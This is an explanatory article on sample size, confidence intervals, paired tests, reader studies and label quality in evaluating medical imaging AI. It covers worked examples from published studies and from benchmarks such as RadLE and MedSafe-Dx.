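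They then drew 10,000 test sets from each population at each of nine sizes, from 10 to 250 cases, and calculated an interval from each set. They measured the intervals' average width and their coverage, which is the share that contained the true score. For some classification scores, they also tried sets of up to 5,000 cases. The project took about 250,000 hours of computing time, but a single bootstrap interval usually takes seconds.

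These are the sizes needed for a given width in a typical task:

| Score | Total width | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 0.10 | about 50 |
| Classification | 0.10 | about 250 |
| Average Dice | 0.05 | about 250 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.05 | about 1,000 |
| AUC | 0.05 | more than 1,000 |

A width of 0.10 means five points either side of the score. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the model gets right, averaged across classes, so with two classes it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Individual tasks varied a lot, and a quarter of the outlining combinations reached a width of 0.05 with fewer than 50 cases.

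Wilson's method was best for accuracy in very small samples. With 10 cases, its typical coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The difference hardly mattered above 25 cases. For average Dice with 10 cases, the best method was the *t* interval, which is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, with a larger multiple for smaller samples. Its coverage was 92.5%, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. However, the typical classification interval with 10 cases was about 0.5 wide, so such a small set is not useful even when coverage is good.

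The percentile bootstrap was the most robust method. BCa often did slightly better for the mean, especially when a few very bad outlines skewed the scores, but it failed badly for the median, and its coverage got worse as the test sets grew. BCa estimates its acceleration term by leaving out one case at a time, which gives at most three different values of the median, however many cases there are, and that is too little information for a good estimate. BCa is the default bootstrap method in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so a researcher who reports a median Dice without changing that setting may publish a bad interval.

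The "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the percentile interval around the measured score, was nearly always the worst of the three. For a score of 9 out of 10, it gives an interval of 80% to 110%. The one exception was average precision calculated separately for each class, where it beat the other two. Methods that guarantee their coverage at any sample size gave intervals far wider than necessary. The best known of these, Hoeffding's inequality, typically gave intervals more than three times as wide as the others.

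The worst failures came from test sets dominated by one class. In one collection of skin photographs, 98% of the lesions were benign. For six models that were about 98% accurate, percentile bootstrap intervals from 50 cases contained the true accuracy only 57% to 59% of the time. As with 20 correct out of 20, a sample with no errors gives an interval from 100% to 100%. A model that called every lesion benign would be 98.2% accurate and would make no errors in about 40% of 50-case test sets. For balanced accuracy, the intervals contained the true value as little as 8% of the time, since many samples of 50 contained no malignant lesion.

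Some of the simulation's populations came from small sets, including a classification task with 53 cases, and smoothing those 53 results can't reveal a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of them. André and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other smoothing methods, so the ranking of interval methods is fairly secure. The numbers of cases are rough guides, because they depend on how much scores vary in a particular task.

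### Why outlines need fewer cases

A yes/no answer is either right or wrong, while a Dice score can show that an outline was nearly right. According to André and colleagues, a classification result provides one bit of information per patient, and an outline provides roughly one bit per pixel.

The pixels in an outline are far from independent, so a 10,000-pixel outline doesn't provide as much information as 10,000 patients. Segmentation needs fewer cases than classification because Dice scores vary less between patients than right-or-wrong scores do. At 80% accuracy, right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, while the median for Dice in the simulation was 0.22. The number of cases needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so classification needs over three times as many cases for the same precision. This advantage would mostly disappear if a program traced most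 lesions well but missed others completely, because the missed lesions would score zero and make Dice scores vary almost as much as right-or-wrong scores.

A smaller test set can also take more work to annotate. One study reported that outlining ten organs took 21 minutes per patient, and at that rate 50 cases would take 17.5 hours. A radiologist could answer yes/no questions on 250 chest X-rays in under five hours, at 70 seconds per X-ray.

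### Several answers from one patient

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If researchers ask a program about 14 findings in each of 100 patients, they get 1,400 answers, but a single blurred image or unusual chest can cause several errors. The answers therefore carry less information than 1,400 answers from different patients.

The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

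Here *m* is the number of answers per patient and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation between answers from the same patient. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.2, or 3.6, and the 1,400 answers are equivalent to about 390 independent ones. For a score of 90%, the margin of error rises from 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. If *ρ* were 0.05, the answers would be equivalent to about 850 independent ones. If it were 1, each patient's 14 answers would be all right or all wrong, and the 1,400 answers would be equivalent to only 100.

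Researchers can estimate *ρ* from their own results. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026), which had several slides per patient, gives the formula

*ρ* = (*B* − *W*) / [*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*]

where *B* is the mean square between patients, *W* is the mean square within patients, and *k* is the number of slides per patient, adjusted if it varies.

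Nechaev and colleagues pooled 16 findings in 229 patients into 3,664 assessments and reported an overall AUC of 0.883, with an interval from 0.872 to 0.894. They do not describe any adjustment for having 16 answers from each patient. If *ρ* were 0.2, the assessments would be worth about 920 independent ones and the interval would be roughly twice as wide, from 0.86 to 0.91. (The design effect is only approximate for AUC.)

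Repeated images of the same patient cause the same problem. For 416 chest X-ray models, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated how far apart patient groups would score by chance, first treating every image as independent and then keeping each patient's images together. Keeping them together made the chance differences 1.15 times as large for AUC, 1.44 times for sensitivity and 2.14 times for the false-alarm rate. Squaring the last figure gives a design effect of about 4.6, so 1,000 images without the finding gave about as much precision as 220 independent ones. The false-alarm rate may be affected most because many patients have a long series of X-rays without the finding, and a model that raises a false alarm on one is likely to do so on the next.

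The usual remedy is to bootstrap by patient, as described in *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of AI on medical records. Each repetition draws as many patients as the test set holds, with replacement, and keeps every case from each patient drawn. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases drawn, which varies a little between repetitions. After many repetitions, the percentiles of these scores give the interval, as before. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) used this method for AUC because both DeLong's method and the ordinary bootstrap assume that images are independent.

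Sometimes the groups are not obvious. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) used 681 test images from colonoscopies, many of them frames from the same video. It sorted the frames into 273 sequences by appearance and resampled whole sequences to check its main intervals.

### Choosing the number of cases in advance

Turning the standard error formula round gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin of error *d*:

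*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Nechaev and colleagues expected a sensitivity of 81% and wanted a margin of 10 points, which requires 59 positive cases. They assumed an average prevalence of 25%, so they needed 59 / 0.25, or 236 scans. They selected 250 and had 229 left after exclusions.

Six of the 16 findings had fewer than 59 positive cases, which the average prevalence did not show. Urinary stones had only 22, for which the same formula gives a margin of 16 points. At the 9.6% prevalence of stones in this set, including 59 patients with stones would have required about 615 scans. A team that needs a precise estimate for every finding has to base the sample size on the rarest one, or enrich the set with positive cases.

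A margin of five points instead of ten would have required 237 positive cases instead of 59, and about 950 scans in total. The number also depends on the score the team expects. If the team had expected 50% instead of 81%, it would have needed 96 positive cases with the ten-point margin. Without a good estimate, 50% is the cautious choice because it gives the largest number of cases.

Researchers can also choose the number of cases so that the study can rule out an unacceptable value. Weitz, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of an AI-powered visualization software platform for precision surgery*, tested a program that outlines breast tumours on MRI. They first needed to know how often radiologists would approve the outlines intended as the reference standard, and set 65% as the lowest acceptable rate. They calculated that 88 cases would let a one-sided exact interval exclude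 65% if the true rate was 75%, and they collected 100 to allow for missing reviews. Such a plan needs extra cases because, with a true rate of exactly 75%, about half of all 88-case studies would measure less than that, so the chance of excluding 65% is only a little better than even.

### What the interval leaves out

An interval ignores label error and describes only patients like those in the test set. In the study by Weitz and colleagues, the program's median Dice was 83.4% on 46 test cases from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 75.6% on 74 cases from a hospital that had supplied none. Judging by the spread of the scores, an interval around the first figure would have run from about 78% to 85%, which excludes the second. The team suggests a different mix of tumour stages as one possible reason for the lower score. A thousand more cases from the original hospitals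 would have narrowed the interval but not brought it closer to 75.6%.

An overall interval also does not apply to each group of patients within the set. If the 20 collapsed lungs in the made-up example were divided equally among four age groups, each group would have five, and finding four of them would give an interval from 38% to 96%. Sutariya and Petersen built a test set with 35 positive cases per finding for each of five racial groups, where enough were available. Even with 35 cases, a sensitivity of 80% in one group would have an interval from 64% to 90%.

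Comparing many small groups also makes it likely that some will look bad by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, using a test set of 11,179 patients. If a typical model had the same true AUC in all four racial groups, the best and worst measured AUCs would still differ by about 0.046 on average. The gap would have to reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant, before any correction for testing many models. They found no significant differences in AUC between racial groups in that collection, but stress that this is not evidence of equal performance.

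Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false alarms but miss more real differences. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) calculated Wilson intervals for each group's sensitivity and specificity, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. For 20 groups, an equivalent correction to the intervals would make them about 54% wider. A 100-case test set has too few patients to offset this widening, so it can usually reveal only a very large failure in a small group.

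## Can a small set show that one model beats another, or beats radiologists?

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. Suppose model A scores 85% and model B scores 75% on the same 100 cases. Their intervals, 77% to 91% and 66% to 82%, overlap. But researchers can also compare the models case by case. If A was right on every case that B was right on, plus ten more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

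### Two models on the same cases

Now suppose the lead is five points instead of ten:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| A wrong | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 11 cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the 77 that both got right and the 12 that both got wrong don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 11 cases would be like a coin toss, with either model equally likely to be the one that was right. The chance that 11 tosses split 8–3 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 464 in 2,048, or 0.23. This is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

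The same five-point lead can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |

Even a 5–0 split misses the usual threshold, so a five-point lead on 100 cases can never be significant by this test. A six-point lead can be, but only if B is never right where A is wrong. So if A's true lead is five points, every 100-case study that finds a significant lead for A must overestimate it.

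A confidence interval for the lead is more informative than the p-value. Its standard error depends mainly on the number of disagreements:

√[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

Here *b* is the number of cases that only A got right, and *c* is the number that only B got right. For the 8–3 split, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. If the models had seen different patients, the standard error would have been 5.4 points and the interval would have run from −6 to 16. Pairing makes a small set more useful, but 100 cases are still too few. If the models disagree on 11% of cases and A is truly five points better, a study needs about 340 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result. For a one-point lead, it needs about 8,600.

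Comparisons of sensitivity are harder still because they use only the positive cases. With 20 collapsed lungs in the set, A would have to find at least six that B missed and miss none that B found, a lead of at least 30 percentage points.

Other scores have paired tests too. For AUC, researchers can use a paired version of DeLong's method. For Dice, they can subtract one model's score from the other's on each case and test whether the average difference is zero. A bootstrap works for any score, as long as researchers use each redrawn set of cases for both models.

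### Published claims of superiority

Most published leads are much smaller than five points. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, 126 on classification and 221 on outlining. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed existing ones, but few supported the claim with a significance test. The median lead was 0.01, or one point, for both accuracy and Dice. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for outlining.

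For each paper that gave enough detail, the team estimated what they called the probability of a false claim, which is the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner. For classification, the calculation uses the same disagreements as McNemar's test. With a flat prior, A's true share of the disagreements has a Beta(*b* + 1, *c* + 1) posterior distribution, and the probability of a false claim is the probability that this share is below one-half.

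Given the 8–3 split and the flat prior, there is a 7% chance that B is at least as good as A. The p-value of 0.23 measures something different, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the models are equally good.

For Dice, the team used the average lead, the spread of each model's scores and the correlation between them:

probability = *t*ₙ₋₁(−√*n* × lead / √(*s*A² + *s*B² − 2*rs*A*s*B))

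Here *s* and *r* are the standard deviations and the correlation, and *t*ₙ₋₁ converts the result into a probability. If one model leads by 0.01 on 62 cases, with a correlation of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.22 for both models, the probability of a false claim is 33%.

It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Only 43 classification papers and 131 outlining papers reported enough information to calculate it.

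The 86% is not the share of claims that are false, because the probability of a false claim can't, by definition, exceed 50% for any paper. Taken at face value, the published percentages imply that the runner-up was as good or better in between 8 and 16 of the 43 classification papers and between 12 and 30 of the 131 outlining papers. Most of the winners probably were better, but a reader can't tell which ones.

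Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a classification study needs at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median, to show that a lead of 0.01 is real. An outlining study would need 620 cases, ten times the median. That may be too few for difficult tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.22, 620 cases would still leave an 8% chance of a false claim.

The main weakness of the analysis is that it had to estimate how often two models are right on the same cases, because papers don't usually report this. The team ran five types of image-recognition network on 12 other medical tasks and found that two models were typically both right on 67% of cases. They then assumed 67% for every classification paper, unless the paper's own scores made that impossible.

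It is impossible for any pair of accurate models. If one is right on 86% of cases and the other on 85%, both must be right on at least 71%. When this problem arose, the team used the nearest possible value, which is 71% in this example. But that value leaves no cases that both models got wrong, which is hard to believe because some images mislead nearly everyone. It also means the models disagree as often as possible, which makes the lead look less certain than it probably is.

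With 500 images, this assumption gives a 34% probability of a false claim. If both models were instead wrong on 10% of cases, the probability would be 23%, and the number of images needed to bring it below 5% would fall from about 7,800 to about 2,400. The adjustment affects every pair of models whose average accuracy is above 83.5%.

The broad conclusion still holds, since 23% is far above 5%, and the team got similar results when they replaced 67% with lower and higher values from the same 12 tasks. The probabilities for individual papers are much less reliable. Anyone with the models' case-by-case answers could replace the borrowed value with one counted from those answers.

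### Using the same cases again and again

These calculations all assume that researchers chose the two models before looking at the test results. Christodoulou and colleagues list testing repeatedly on the same cases and reporting only the best result as a major cause of false claims.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model on 100 test cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% on average. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best will still score about 85%, a five-point gain that comes only from picking the luckiest version. On 500 cases, the same search would add only two or three points. Small test sets are therefore less precise, and reusing them to choose a model inflates its score more.

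An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because the calculation leaves out the 19 versions that lost. Some of the MICCAI papers may have this problem, because the survey counted any separate group of cases as a test set. That included groups that papers called "validation" sets, which researchers normally use to choose between versions.

A whole field can overuse a test set in the same way, when each team tries a few models on a public set and publishes the ones that do well. Keeping the cases private helps, as the RSNA does with half of its chest X-ray benchmark, but picking the best of many models still involves luck.

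Leaderboards make many comparisons at once. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and even if all 20 were equally good, nine or ten pairs would be expected to differ significantly at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. On 100 cases, a model would then need to lead another by at least 13 points for the difference to be significant, even if it was right on every case the other got right.

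Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which tests whether language models recognise patients with serious conditions, is an example from outside radiology. Intervals based on resampling the cases distinguish 140 of its 190 pairs of models. When Cortico also resamples the medical conditions, because another test might include different diseases, the intervals distinguish only 86 pairs. Neither count is corrected for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about ten differences, so most of the 140 are probably real. The leaderboard separates strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't identify the best, because the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, can't be distinguished from four others, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

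Organisers can also check how stable a ranking is by ranking the entries again on each bootstrap sample. CHIMERA-Agent's *Scoring and evaluation* page describes this method for a medical AI competition. In the example with the 8–3 split, A would come first in about 91% of the bootstrap samples, tie in about 4% and lose in about 5%.

### Radiologists are a sample too

Comparing a model with radiologists adds another source of chance, the choice of radiologists. If four radiologists each read the same 100 cases, their average accuracy depends on which four took part as well as on the cases. Several of them are likely to misread the same difficult case, so their 400 reads carry less information than 400 reads of different patients by different radiologists.

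For *J* radiologists who all read the same *n* cases, the variance of their average accuracy is roughly

reader variance / *J* + case variance / *n* + remaining variance / (*J* × *n*)

Reader variance measures how much radiologists differ in skill. Case variance measures how much cases differ in difficulty. The remainder covers everything else, such as a good radiologist's lapse on an easy case. Suppose the average radiologist is 80% accurate, and individual radiologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points, so that the reader variance is 0.0025. If the case variance is 0.05 and the remainder 0.1075, the standard errors are:

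| Radiologists | Cases | Reads | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.6 points |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 1.5 points |

Treating the 400 reads as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points, which is far too small. The table also shows that adding radiologists can use reading time better than adding cases. Here, having four times as many radiologists helps almost as much as having ten times as many cases, and it takes less than half as many reads.

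Adding cases cannot make up for having very few radiologists. With four, the variation between radiologists alone contributes 2.5 points to the standard error. The multiplier for a 95% interval is also 3.18 instead of 1.96, because four radiologists give only a rough estimate of how much radiologists vary. Even with unlimited cases, the interval would therefore extend eight points either side of the average. With three radiologists, as in the Taiwanese study of collapsed lungs, the multiplier is 4.3.

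Multi-reader multi-case analysis handles both kinds of variation together. Most such studies ask whether radiologists do better with an AI program than without it. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published one of the two standard methods in 1992. For each radiologist, with and without the program, it works like this:

1. Calculate the AUC on all *n* cases.
2. Leave out one case and calculate the AUC again.
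3. Multiply the full AUC by *n*, and subtract *n* − 1 times the reduced AUC. The result, called a pseudovalue, represents that case's contribution.
4. Repeat for every case.

If the AUC on 100 cases is 0.900 and leaving out one case lowers it to 0.899, the pseudovalue for that case is 90 − 99 × 0.899 = 0.999. If leaving out another case, on which the radiologist did badly, raises the AUC to 0.905, the pseudovalue is 0.405. An analysis of variance then treats both the radiologists and the cases as random samples.

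Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette's method, from 1995, works with each radiologist's AUC directly. The variance of the average difference between reading with and without the program is

(2/*J*) × [*V* + *E* − *C*₁ + (*J* − 1)(*C*₂ − *C*₃)]

*V* measures how much the program's benefit varies between radiologists, and *E* is the error variance of a single AUC. The other terms are covariances between errors, which arise because everyone reads the same cases. *C*₁ applies to one radiologist with and without the program, *C*₂ to two radiologists under the same condition, and *C*₃ to two radiologists under different conditions. As the number of radiologists grows, the variance approaches 2(*C*₂ − *C*₃), and only more cases can reduce it further.

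### A mammography study with 17 readers

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) used the Obuchowski–Rockette approach at a hospital in Singapore. They collected mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. The other half had either a benign biopsy result or no cancer diagnosis during two years of follow-up. Four consultants, four senior trainees and nine junior trainees read all 500 cases without AI. After a month's break, they read them again in a different order with the AI program FxMammo, for a total of 17,000 reads.

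The team followed published advice to use at least four readers when results are meant to apply to other readers and cases, with at least four consultants and at least four senior trainees. But everyone read without AI first, so practice at the task could explain some of the improvement.

On its own, FxMammo had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the consultants. The difference wasn't significant (95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05, p = 0.21), although the paper's results section calls FxMammo's AUC "significantly higher". The program's lead over the junior trainees was much better supported, at 0.07 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.10.

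The consultants' interval, 0.89 to 0.92, is about as narrow as a standard formula would give for 2,000 different women, but four consultants read the same 500 cases. It therefore probably leaves out most of the uncertainty about how other consultants would perform, and the interval for the difference is a better guide.

AI assistance raised the senior trainees' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1%, a significant improvement. Their AUC rose by 0.027, but the interval included zero (−0.014 to 0.068). The juniors' AUC rose by only 0.008. Higher sensitivity with almost the same specificity is good for patients. But Goh and colleagues chose AUC as the main outcome, and they did not show that AI assistance improved it for trainees.

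A comparison with a fixed group of radiologists can still be worthwhile. A hospital might want to know only whether a program outperforms the four radiologists it employs, in which case it can ignore reader variance. The result would not show that the program outperforms radiologists in general.

### When a study finds no significant difference

With AI help, the senior trainees' AUC was 0.02 below the consultants' (p = 0.051). Goh and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable, but a p-value above 0.05 means only that the study did not establish a difference. A small study will usually fail to establish one even if it exists.

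Suppose a model and a radiologist read the same 50 cases. Only the model is right on three of them, and only the radiologist is right on eight. The p-value is again 0.23, but the model is now ten percentage points worse, with an interval from 23 points worse to 3 points better. A paper could accurately report "no significant difference", but it could not justify claiming equal performance, because the model may be much worse.

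Language models' results on quiz cases can be misread in the same way. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a test of 95 quiz questions by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health. OpenAI's o1 scored 59%, which other researchers have since cited as "statistically matching" expert radiologists. On 95 questions, a score of 59% has a confidence interval from about 49% to 68%, so a model could match radiologists statistically and still be several points worse.

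A non-inferiority study puts the burden of proof on the model. Before collecting any results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of performance they would accept. The model passes only if the whole interval for the difference lies above that loss. To show equivalence, the interval must also stay below a matching limit on the other side. With a five-point margin, the possible results include these:

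| Interval, model minus radiologists | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| −23 to +3 points | No | No |
| −3 to +3 points | No | Yes |
| −4 to −1 points | Yes, model worse | Yes |
| +1 to +9 points | Yes, model better | Yes |

The third row is consistent because the study has shown that the model is slightly worse, but within the accepted limit.

A non-inferiority study usually needs more than 100 cases. If a model and a radiologist disagree on 10 of 100 cases but score the same accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about six points either side of zero. With a five-point margin, the model fails, because the study can't rule out that it is more than five points worse. If their true accuracy is equal, the study needs about 310 cases for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

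Researchers can abuse the margin by setting it so wide that almost any model passes. A drop of five percentage points in sensitivity means missing one more cancer in every 20. Researchers therefore have to base the margin on what the loss would mean for patients, and set it before they see the data.

This approach would have given Goh and colleagues a more useful claim about the mammograms than the one they made. The interval for FxMammo allows a deficit of up to 0.01 against the consultants, so it would have been non-inferior to them with a margin of 0.05 set in advance. For the senior trainees with AI help, the interval allows a deficit of up to 0.039, so they would have passed with a margin of 0.05 but failed with one of 0.03.

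The same issue arises with outlines. In *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a test that needs no reference standard. For each image, they average the difference (1 minus Dice) between the program's outline and each expert's, then subtract the average difference between pairs of experts. If the program's Dice with three radiologists averages 0.77 and the radiologists' Dice with one another averages 0.80, the result is 0.23 − 0.20, or 0.03. The final score is the average over all images, with a confidence interval.

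An interval entirely above zero means the program agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other. An interval that includes zero means the test hasn't found a difference, but Hu and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that the program and the experts are the same. For example, with 50 images and a standard deviation of 0.12, an average of 0.03 would have an interval from about 0 to 0.06.

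This warning matters a great deal if anyone uses the test to approve products. If an interval that includes zero were enough to pass, a developer could improve a weak program's chances by testing it on fewer images. A non-inferiority margin reverses that incentive because a larger test set makes it easier for a good program to pass.

The method also favors a program that draws average outlines, because an outline midway between the experts' outlines can agree with each of them better than they agree with one another. Such an outline may be desirable for measuring an organ's size, but its higher agreement doesn't show that the program locates a lesion's edge more accurately than the experts do.

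### Radiology's Last Exam

In September 2025 the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released results from the benchmark Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE). It had 50 difficult cases, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Models and people had to name the diagnosis from a single image, without the patient's history. Experts marked the answers without knowing who had given them, and could award partial credit.

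Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5, the best of the five AI models tested, scored 30%. In November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's new model, scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its API.

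The published scores don't show which cases each reader got right, so nobody outside the lab can run a paired test. But the totals limit the possible splits. GPT-5 earned 15 marks, and a typical radiologist missed about eight cases. At worst for the radiologist, GPT-5 solved all eight of those, which would mean a 35–8 split in the radiologist's favour. This table gives the best and worst possibilities for each lead, treating each group's average as the score of one typical member and rounding half-marks up:

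| Lead | Size in cases | Strongest possible split | Weakest possible split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist over GPT-5 | 27 | 27–0, p < 0.001 | 35–8, p < 0.001 |
| Radiologist over Gemini (web) | 16 | 16–0, p < 0.001 | 24–8, p = 0.007 |
| Trainee over GPT-5 | 8 | 8–0, p = 0.008 | 23–15, p = 0.26 |
| Gemini (API) over trainee | 6 | 6–0, p = 0.03 | 27–21, p = 0.47 |
| Gemini (web) over trainee | 3 | 3–0, p = 0.25 | 26–23, p = 0.78 |

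The radiologists' 53-point lead over GPT-5 is significant no matter which cases each got right, so fifty cases were more than enough to show it. The lead would also hold if radiologists varied considerably. If individual radiologists' true scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the average of four could be off by about 16 points, far less than the lead. The 32-point lead over Gemini probably holds too, but by a smaller margin.

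The results do not establish the claim in the November title. Gemini's web score was only three marks higher than the trainees' average, a difference that could not be statistically significant whichever cases each got right. The trainees' 45% is well within the interval for Gemini's score of 51%, which runs from about 38% to 64%. The comparison also depends on four trainees, and another four might easily have averaged 51%.

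Gemini scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 in three API runs. That four-mark range is wider than its three-mark lead over the trainees, although Datta and colleagues take the scores as confirmation that its performance is stable. The 57% average is better evidence that Gemini had overtaken the trainees, since all three runs beat their 45%. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance variation in the model's answers, but doesn't reduce the effect of which 50 cases were chosen. A six-case lead would be statistically significant only if Gemini had solved nearly every case that a typical trainee solved.

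The lab also concluded that longer deliberation brought limited diagnostic benefit, because GPT-5 scored 25% at its low reasoning setting and 26% at its high one. If the two settings' results differed on ten of the 50 cases, the interval for the gain would run from about −11 to 13 points, which is compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

The improvement from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.0 Pro is less doubtful. The score rose from 30% to 57%, a difference of more than 13 cases, and Gemini's worst run was 11 marks above GPT-5's score. The 50 cases were enough to show that models were improving quickly, but not when one overtook the trainees.

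RadLE 2.0 followed in 2026 and tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer now comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer gains full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy.

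With 200 cases, the new set has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a score near 50%, instead of 13. That may still be too few cases to confirm the radiologists' 231-point lead, because each case is worth up to ten points either way and scores could vary widely between cases. If the standard deviation is seven points for the model and five for the radiologists' average, the margin of error for the lead is between 200 and 240 points, before any allowance for the choice of radiologists. The lead is therefore less secure than the gap between radiologists and GPT-5 on the original 50 cases.

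Picking the top model out of 16 partly offsets this. Claude Fable 5 probably came first partly through luck, so its score is more likely to be too high than too low, and the radiologists' lead over it might well be larger on a fresh set of cases. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often, so part of the gap reflects guessing rather than a failure to recognise disease.

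The near-tie in accuracy needs the most caution. If Gemini 3 Pro was right and a typical radiologist wrong, or the reverse, in 40% of cases, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy would be about nine points on 200 cases. A study would need about 1,680 cases for an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate readers are within five points of each other.

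## Can cheaper labels or better sampling make up for few expert annotations?

Few teams can pay radiologists to label the thousand or more cases that a close comparison requires. Many use cheaper labels from an AI model or from software that extracts them from old reports. Others keep expert labels but choose more carefully which cases the radiologists read. Cheap labels are most useful when experts also check a random sample of them, because researchers can then measure the errors and correct the score.

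### Labels from written reports

Hospitals already have a radiologist's written report for nearly every scan, so software can label hundreds of thousands of X-rays at almost no cost. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert got most of their labels this way. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two board-certified radiologists check 120 X-rays from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists either agreed with the label or proposed a different one. This table gives both radiologists' agreement:

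| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All 120 X-rays | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

With only 20 X-rays per label, the individual figures are rough. An agreement of 15% has a 95% interval from 5% to 36%. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about 20% of the X-rays, so some of the disagreement with the labels comes from images that are hard to read.

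Most of the disagreement between radiologists and the labels seems to come from software misreading the reports. When at least one radiologist rejected a label, Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report. The report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert. The published MIMIC-CXR categories add up to 74, so one of those counts is slightly off. In one example, the software recorded pneumonia because the report contained the word, although the radiologist had written that nothing suggested it.

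The totals in the last row make the collections look worse than they are, because the six labels are not equally common. In the part of MIMIC-CXR that Rafferty and Rajan used for their other experiments, 45% of the X-rays had the label "no finding" and only 4% had "lung cancer". Weighting each label's agreement by how common it is raises the totals for MIMIC-CXR from 52% and 59% to 69% and 73%, but those for CheXpert rise only to 55% and 57%. More than a quarter of the labels are still in dispute, and weighting doesn't change the agreement on collapsed lung.

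Better software could fix the misreadings, but report labels would still differ from image labels. Fytas and colleagues had people rather than software label both the reports and the images of the same 650 patients. The two people who read the reports agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.94 on four common findings. Yet 59% of the findings that radiologists marked on the images were negative in the reports, and 40% of the findings in the reports were negative on the images. Doctors who write reports know the patient's history, which helps them name a cause, and they may leave out findings that don't matter for that patient.

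The effect of the choice of labels on scores depends on the finding. For consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills part of the lung, the models' average AUC was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels. The model that ranked first on image labels ranked 13th on report labels. For pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history, the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. One model ranked first on the average of the four findings with either set of labels.

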